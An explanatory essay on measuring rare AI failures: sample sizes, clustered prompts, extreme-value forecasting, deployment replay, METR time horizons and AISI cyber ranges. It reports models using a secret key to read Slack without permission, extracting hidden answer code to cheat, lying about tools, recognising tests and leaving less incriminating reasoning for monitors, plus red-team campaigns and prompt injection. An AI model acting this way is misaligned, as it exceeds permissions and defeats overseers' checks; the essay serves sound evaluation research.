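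When the higher harm rate is above 1 in 750, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur calculates that at 1 in 100 it carries 1.4 times as much evidence. This is correct but easy to misunderstand, because at that rate both results favour the safer model. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 should fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure is fewer than expected. With this many trials, one failure counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 1 in 375.

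All these comparisons concern how often a model fails. One reproducible failure is enough to show that it can fail at all.

### Why similar prompts count for less

The formula applies only when trials are independent, but test writers often produce many versions of the same idea. According to *LJ-Bench* (2026), the AdvBench benchmark has 24 questions about bombs. Most are highly correlated, and they often differ by only a word or two. A model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest, so 24 refusals are much weaker evidence than 24 refusals of unrelated requests.

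Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of prompts in each cluster of similar ones, and r is the correlation between results within a cluster. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. It equals the number of prompts when r is 0 and the number of clusters when r is 1, because all the prompts in a cluster then succeed or fail together.

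Suppose the 520 messages at Tarn Cottages came in clusters of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within clusters. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 520 messages give about as much information as 153 independent ones. Using 153 in the rule of three would raise the upper bound from 1 in 174 to about 1 in 51.

That last step is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes how much an average varies and was not meant for zero counts. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows the harm rate to differ between clusters. With the same figures, this model gives an upper bound of about 1 in 86. If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, it also raises the chance of a clean result from 59% to about 77%.

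Correlations in real tests vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured them for school maths problems written from templates and for software tasks taken from shared code repositories. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, reports them for questions written from the same rule.

| Test | What prompts in a cluster share | Prompts per cluster | Correlation | Design effect |
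|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (Qiu) | A template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| Software tasks (Qiu) | A code repository | 20 | 0.037 | 1.7 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | A maintenance rule | About 45 | About 0.9 | About 40 |

By this measure, a hundred maths problems from ten templates count as only about 13 independent ones, and all of *DiagnosticIQ* counts as about 130 independent questions.

None of these tests measures harmful behaviour. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, which uses four sets of prompts for attacking language models. They grouped prompts with similar wording and counted each group as one sample. The usual method of counting every prompt overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

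Testers also can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because there is no variation to measure when every trial has the same outcome. They need another source for it, and Qiu shows that earlier results can help. For the software tasks, the results of ten earlier systems predicted, to within 3%, how much a typical new system's score would vary when the tasks came from only a few repositories, though the prediction was less accurate when they all came from one. But a correlation measured on common outcomes may not apply to rare ones. When Qiu scored the same maths problems by whether any of 16 attempts succeeded, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.28, and the estimates ranged from 0 to 0.61.

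Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can produce the most extreme clustering. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, all 520 results may depend on that one factor. Rewording the prompts won't help if the model still recognises the test.

### One answer to each prompt

Many suites collect a single answer to each prompt, although a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models without trying to get around their safeguards. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model choosing the most probable word or word fragment at every step. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

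The 74% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. It also depends on an automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge made such errors less often, at least on Olmo's answers. Even so, the experiment shows that one safe answer to a request is weak evidence that the next 10,000 will all be safe.

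Collecting more answers to the same prompt and testing more prompts provide different information. If Tarn Cottages collected ten thousand answers to one message, it would learn a great deal about how the AI handles that message but little about how it handles any other.

### An audit of eight suites

Kaur applied these calculations to the eight suites, which include AdvBench and HarmBench. The only fact about each suite that Kaur used was its number of items. Based on published estimates, Kaur assumed harm rates of 1% for the most advanced models and 8% for common kinds of harm. The audit therefore measures whether the suites are big enough, given those rates, not whether their questions are good.

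At the 1% rate, Kaur simulated how often each suite would detect that one model was half as harmful as another. Statisticians call this the power of a test and usually aim for at least 80%.

| Suite | Items | Power to tell a 1% harm rate from 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight suites reached 80% power, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. On AdvBench, for example, the worse model should fail on about five of the 520 prompts and the better one on about three, so chance can easily reverse their order. At the assumed rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

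Setting an upper bound on one model's harm rate is easier than comparing two models. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes 299 trials with no harmful response, and every suite except XSTest has at least that many prompts. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 such trials, and no suite has that many prompts. A model with that rate would still give no harmful responses to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time.

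These comparisons are rough because the suites measure different things. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur puts all eight suites on one scale because people cite them to support the same kind of claim about safety. Assuming different rates would change the percentages, but suites of this size could still rule out only common failures.

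### Searching for failures

The main objection to applying Kaur's limit to red teaming is that a good red team looks for weaknesses and adapts to each reply instead of picking prompts at random. It may therefore find in an afternoon a failure that random prompts would miss for years. The objection is partly right, because the second theorem covers only independent trials with a fixed harm rate and doesn't limit how quickly a skilled attacker can find a failure.

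The clean-result formula still works for a search if testers count whole campaigns and replace the harm rate with the chance that one campaign finds a failure. Suppose that nine out of ten campaigns would succeed against an unsafe assistant. An unsafe assistant would then have a 10% chance of passing one campaign and a 1% chance of passing two. A benchmark would need about 2,300 clean prompts to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 as firmly as one clean campaign rules out an unsafe assistant. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and real testers would have to measure it, along with how often the same method reports failures in safe models.

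A campaign of a hundred linked messages counts as one trial because the messages tend to succeed or fail together. If a tester at Tarn Cottages pretends to be a cleaner and the assistant rejects the story as false at the third message, the other 97 messages will probably fail for the same reason. Multiplying the chances as if each message were a separate trial would therefore exaggerate the evidence. Kaur suggests using a different tester for the next trial, or a different random starting point if a program runs the attack.

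Miscounting trials can change the bound greatly. If twenty testers each send a hundred messages and none gets a code, staff might claim 2,000 clean trials and an upper bound of 1 in 667. They actually have twenty trials, one per tester, and the exact upper bound is about 1 in 7. This bound applies to the chance that a campaign succeeds, not the chance that an ordinary conversation goes wrong.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even a search that finds an input causing a failure does not show how often that failure occurs. A red team that gets a door code has found a flaw to fix, but it can't tell the company how many codes to expect to lose in August.

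### Measuring rare failures with fewer trials

Counting rare failures directly takes many samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring a rate of about 1 in 100,000 may take a million samples, which would contain only about ten failures. Kaur says the limit on how rare a failure a clean result can rule out would change if someone showed that adaptive methods could avoid the steep rise in the number of samples needed as harm becomes rarer.

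Several teams have reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They make an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered version fails in 50 of 500 runs, and each failing answer is 1,000 times as likely as it was in the original. Each failure then counts as one thousandth of a failure, and the original model's estimated harm rate is 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about that size with 500 samples, and their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

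Reichherzer and colleagues combined this approach with another estimate that extends the trend from the altered model back to the original. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, they estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Yang and colleagues studied events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. Their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct counting, even after including the computation used to train the altered model. The larger efficiency gains for rarer events suggest that the computation required need not rise as steeply as Kaur's formula implies, although the teams used different models and tasks.

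These results don't contradict the second theorem, because the teams didn't draw independent trials from the original model. They show that testers can measure how often a failure occurs even when it is too rare to count directly. So far the evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. Testers must also specify the failure in advance, and the altered model must fail in the same ways as the original. If it rarely fails in one of those ways, the estimate will usually be too low. All three methods need access to the model's inner workings or its exact word probabilities, so an outside tester who can only send messages and read replies still has to count failures one trial at a time.

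## Forecasting failures at deployment volume from small tests

If a model fails once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. But the same model should fail about 1,000 times in a billion queries, and popular language models answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to forecast such failures before release from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries.

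### More information from each query

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it will be harmful.

Suppose staff at Tarn Cottages test two messages from impostors. One has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a door code from the assistant, and the other has a 1 in a trillion chance. If staff try each message once, the assistant will almost certainly refuse both, so the messages will look equally safe if staff only count failures. Their elicitation probabilities show that the first is 100 million times as likely to get a code.

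Staff could estimate these probabilities by sampling thousands of answers to each message. Jones and colleagues mostly wrote one harmful sentence for each topic instead, and used the probability the model gave to each word to calculate how likely it was to produce that sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. If the chosen sentence is "The code is 4471", for example, the estimate leaves out "Your code is 4471".

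They used elicitation probabilities to forecast three kinds of risk:

| Measure | Meaning | At Tarn Cottages |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among all the queries | The chance that the season's most dangerous message gets a code |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold | The share of messages that would get a code more than half the time |
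| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once | The chance that the company leaks at least one code all season |

Aggregate risk can be high even when each query carries little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the model leak a code, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%.

### Extending the line

The forecast relies on a pattern in the most dangerous queries. As the number of queries grows, the worst one tends to get worse at a steady rate, once the probabilities are on a suitable scale. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

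score = −log(−log p)

Researchers take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each one against the logarithm of the number of queries in which they would expect to see one score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, that number is about 1,000 for the highest score and about 100 for the tenth highest, because ten of the 1,000 queries were at least that dangerous. They then fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

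Suppose the worst message among 100 has a 1 in a million chance of getting a code, and the worst among 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The score rises by 0.41 for this tenfold increase in messages, and a line through these two points rises another 0.41 for each further tenfold increase.

| Number of messages | Score of the worst message | Its chance of getting a code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
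| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000,000 (forecast) | 0.21 | About 45% |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability from exceeding 1. Between 100 and 1,000 messages, the number of zeros in the odds falls from six to four. If staff subtracted two more zeros for each further tenfold increase, they would predict a certain leak at 100,000 messages and an impossible probability of 100 at a million. The score instead removes a third of the remaining zeros each time, so the probability approaches 1.

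The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a shorter record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, which produces the straight line. They support this assumption with their experimental results and an analogy to how models improve with more training, but they don't prove it. If the elicitation probabilities have a ceiling well below 1, forecasts from the line will eventually be too high.

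Small errors in the test can also cause large errors in the forecast. If the worst of the 100 messages had a 1 in 10 million chance, the line would be steeper and the forecast for 100,000 messages would rise from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 20. If it had a 1 in 100,000 chance, the forecast would fall to about 1 in 360. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this problem, but all ten still come from one small test.

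### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each, trying to draw out dangerous information. The team gave the queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. They then split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that represented use after release, and used the test sets to forecast the worst query in the larger sets.

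For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test and used it to estimate the extremes. The table converts the average errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | About 50 | About 240 |
| Behaviour frequency | About 6 | About 4,500 |
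| Aggregate risk | About 20 | About 330 |

The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk. For a safety test, overestimating is the better error, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

Jones and colleagues report that the line came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk in 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. They also give a figure of 72%, which appears to cover all test sizes, including tests of only 100 queries. Smaller tests gave less accurate forecasts. For forecasts to 10,000 queries, the average error was a factor of about 140 from tests of 100 queries and about 19 from tests of 1,000.

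Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, large misses in the rest raised the average error to a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same cases, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In many of these misses, the forecast and actual probabilities may both have been tiny, such as 1 in a billion and 1 in a million, but that difference matters to a company with a billion queries.

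The team also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and checking them for a keyword that indicated the information was present. They looked at cases where no query in the small test drew out the information more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The forecast gave warning in 75% of these cases.

In a separate experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The team used about 100,000 versions of the standing instructions that tell the model what job it is doing. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's quiz answers may be weak evidence of what it would do with real tools.

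All of these models are now old. Newer ones often write out long reasoning before they answer, so the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning that came before it, and the single-sentence shortcut no longer works. The longest forecasts also covered fewer than a thousand times as many queries as the tests they were based on, while the 45% in the worked example comes from extrapolating a test of 1,000 messages a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend to billions of queries, but in one of their experiments the forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated.

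### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

Importance sampling, described in the previous section, reduces the compute needed to measure each query's elicitation probability. In the version that Angell and colleagues published in April 2026, an automated judge decides whether each answer from the altered model is harmful, so the method doesn't need a prewritten sentence.

If the altered model differs too much from the original, a few answers can dominate the correction, and the estimate will vary widely between runs. Angell and colleagues therefore made the strength of the alteration adjustable and blended the altered model with the original. A program tried different settings on a tenth of the requests and picked the one that should give the steadiest estimates. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 samples of the original model.

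The method also worked on harmless questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. It needed about 5% of the samples that direct counting would take, and it helped most when bad answers were rarest.

These estimates can change greatly with the wording of a request. The team had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated 1 in 200 billion chance of giving a harmful answer, and one rewording raised this to about 1 in 700. The smaller figure is far too low to check by counting harmful answers, but the larger one is enough to show that a result for one wording can't be assumed to hold for all the others.

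Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This supports the general approach of Jones and colleagues, but it is an easier test because the predicted set was only 2.3 times as large as the measured set. Angell and colleagues also split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in one set had a close variant in the other.

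### Replaying past conversations

A forecast from elicitation probabilities needs a stated behaviour and a source of queries. Developers with many users can instead replay real conversations through a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. A program removes identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Other models then label the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that misbehave is the forecast, which OpenAI can compare with the share in real conversations after release.

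OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes a study of about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a model forecast to give 10 bad replies might actually give 15.

The strictest check concerned GPT-5.4. OpenAI filed its first forecasts before the model's March 2026 release. In April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results, it filed new ones from an improved simulation. Some of the 20 revised forecasts were much more accurate than others. The figures here are per 100,000 replies.

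| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and the actual rate tripled when it was forecast to fall. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can currently rely on the method.

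The study also compared its forecasts with a simple guess that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than the guess for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on the study's overall score. Among the behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, it was more accurate for 8 of 11. Developers most want to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell which behaviours will change that much until after release.

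Replaying conversations also lets auditors look for problems that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in an earlier model, GPT-5.1. When the team later simulated that release, their automated audit found the behaviour, so they could have caught it in time. This is encouraging, but it is a single example, and the failure was fairly common.

OpenAI says the replay method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where trouble is likely and then correcting for the oversampling, which would combine the two approaches.

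### Simulating 54,218 coding tasks

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they change files and contact other systems. An unreleased model with live access could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools. This simulator can see what happened in the original task and run code in a copy of the files as they were at the time.

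Williams and colleagues developed the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. They showed a judge model pairs of recordings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated recording for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had the copied files, records of earlier tool use and read-only access to some services.

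OpenAI used the method in September 2026 to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models completed the final step of the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

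Astra received 34 flags at grade 3, or about 1 in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Neither model received a flag at grade 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true grade 4 rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

Part of the improvement may come from the way OpenAI measured it. The monitor judged misbehaviour from each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. The monitor could therefore have missed some bad actions by Astra that it would have flagged in Sol. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the tasks where either model showed these signs made little difference, as Astra still had about 57% fewer grade 3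 flags.

OpenAI published these figures on the day of Astra's release, and they compare two simulations. The closest check against real use comes from earlier models. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own Codex tasks with GPT-5.4, the model misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original work. This shows that the simulated tools were realistic enough for that model, but not that a forecast for a new model will be right. OpenAI also warns that its employees use Codex differently from its customers.

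### When future queries differ from past ones

Every forecast in this section assumes that future queries will resemble those already collected. This seems to hold fairly well over a few months of ordinary use. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor's time and from its own. They estimate that, with a perfect simulation, the difference between the two sets of conversations would have caused errors of a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the larger errors came from flaws in the simulation.

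Forecasts were less accurate when the team used older conversations. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Public data still matters because outside evaluators generally can't see a company's private conversations, as OpenAI notes in a companion post.

Attackers are a bigger problem than gradual change. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, so each query was independent of the model's earlier replies. In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 messages has a 1 in 60 chance of getting a door code, and the forecast assumes that someone sends it once. A thief who discovers this message can send it 200 times, with a 97% chance of getting a code, and then tell others about it. A thief can also try new wordings, and the rewording experiment suggests how much even a small change can achieve.

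Tests with repeated attempts capture some of this. Gray Swan tried to redirect Astra with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for Sol. But those attacks came from a fixed collection, and attackers will keep inventing new ones after a model's release.

Replaying old messages also fails to test new uses. Suppose Tarn Cottages lets its assistant change the locks next spring. Last summer's messages contain no requests to change a lock, so replaying all 200,000 of them would not show how the assistant handles one. More capable models create the same problem, because people will give them work they never gave the old ones. Williams and colleagues say their results shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

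The ChatGPT study also left out existing traffic from business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. If people behave differently in those settings, the forecasts don't cover that behavior.

Linked failures can make a correct average misleading. If the assistant leaks a code in 1 out of 10,000 conversations and the leaks are independent, Tarn Cottages will usually lose between 12 and 28 codes in a season. If instead the assistant leaks nothing in 99 seasons out of 100, but in the other one a bad note spreads between its copies and 2,000 codes get out, the average is still 20 a season. A replay would probably miss the bad season, since it restarts each conversation separately and one copy's new mistakes never reach the others. The formula for aggregate risk has a similar weakness, because it multiplies the chances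 as if each answer were independent.

Developers can correct some of these errors by continuing to forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and refitting the line as new queries arrive. At Tarn Cottages, staff could do this every week and suspend the assistant if the line predicted a serious leak before the end of the season. They would detect a new kind of message soon after guests began to send it, but they would get much less warning of an attack that succeeded on its first day.

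## Threats longer and larger than the largest test task

The assistant at Tarn Cottages completes even the longest task in its suite, so staff can't tell the limit of its ability. Professional suites have the same problem once a model completes their hardest tasks. Two models of very different ability can both get full marks, which shows only that each can do at least the tasks in the suite. If the hardest task takes skilled people a day, the suite can't rule out that a model that completes every task could also carry out an attack that would take them a month.

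### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by their time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes at a 50% success rate. The horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the model spends on it. A long task in METR's sense is one like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

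METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates instead. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which amounts to

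odds of success = (h ÷ t)ᵏ

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is two hours and k is 1, the model has a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

To find h, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out. Suppose the hardest tasks in a suite are five that each take a person 16 hours, and a model completes all five at the first attempt. With k still at 1, the chance of that result depends on the model's true horizon:

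| True horizon | Chance of completing all five tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3% |
| 48 hours | 24% |
| 160 hours | 62% |
| 1,600 hours | 95% |

The result makes a horizon of 16 hours unlikely, but it fits 160 hours well and 1,600 hours even better. Testers could use it to set a lower limit on the horizon, but not an upper one.

METR came close to this position in spring 2026, when it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or more. METR estimated the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and noted on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval starts well below 16 hours, so the true horizon could be shorter than "at least" suggests. The upper end is even less reliable because it depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of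 the curve.

METR (2026) had tried to address the problem that January by enlarging the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the larger suite as "nearly saturated". The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

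### How cheating moves the estimate

Because there are so few long tasks, how a handful of runs are scored can greatly change the result. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

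| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do, because it might also have been able to complete the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempt avoids both errors, but it left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work, so it sets almost no useful upper limit.

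METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion is plausible, but part of the evidence came from the company whose model was being assessed. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

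### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar ceiling in its hacking tests. In its suite of narrow cyber tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and that the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

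AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first full completions of the range, in 3 of the model's 10 attempts. A newer version of the model later completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts. By then four closed models had completed it, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

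The last column of the table gives the true success rates that fit each result at 95% confidence.

| Model | Completed runs | Rates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Best closed model | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

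Ten runs provide very little information about the completion rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and completed nine runs between them, their totals would differ by three or more by chance over a third of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed that range, which gives AISI better reason to think the newer version is stronger.

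The difference between 7% and 65% may matter less to a defender than it seems. An attacker with a 7% chance of success per attempt has about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one full-length run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 20 runs would cost about $1,700.

A model can make twenty attempts that easily only because the range has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route to the end, which a real network may not have. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks once it has access, but can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The completion rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen at a bank, where the first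 failed attempt might alert the security team.

### From single steps to a whole attack

Testing the 32 steps one at a time would be much cheaper than running the whole attack. The results would be hard to use, however, because small differences in the success rate of each step become large differences over a long chain. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, then

chance of finishing = (chance of completing one step)³²

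A model with a 95% chance of success at each of 32 independent steps has a 19% chance of finishing them all, compared with 72% if its chance at each step is 99%. Few short tests can distinguish these two rates, because a model that succeeds at a step 95% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Twenty successes out of 20 are also consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 86%, which would give a chance of finishing all 32 steps below 1%.

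Retries can make the formula's estimate far too low. If a model with a 95% success rate per step notices each failure and can retry that step once, its rate per step rises to 99.75% and its chance of finishing rises from 19% to 92%. Even a model that fails one try in five would finish 77% of the time with two retries at each step. These figures assume that each try is independent and that a failed try does no lasting harm. Many tests are designed so that this assumption holds. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's admission that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake. A defended network would penalize mistakes, so a model that could finish most runs on an undefended range could still fail most runs on a defended one.

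Shared causes of failure also make the formula inaccurate, and its estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose a model misreads the network in one run out of 20, fails every step of that run, and makes no other mistakes. Its success rate at each step is 95%, and so is its chance of finishing. If another model always succeeds at 31 of the steps but can't do the remaining one, its average success rate is about 97%, but it never finishes.

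Real models show some of both patterns. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On METR's tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on "The Last Ones" without finishing any of its 10 runs. Under the simple formula, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about one run in five, and would have a 9% chance of finishing none in ten. This weakly suggests that certain steps were blocking it. AISI notes that when a model stalls, the record of its progress doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for that step or had lost track of a long operation.

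A curve fitted mostly to short tasks has a related weakness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Extending the trend from the 2-to-30-minute range would predict success on longer tasks too early.

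### Computing budgets

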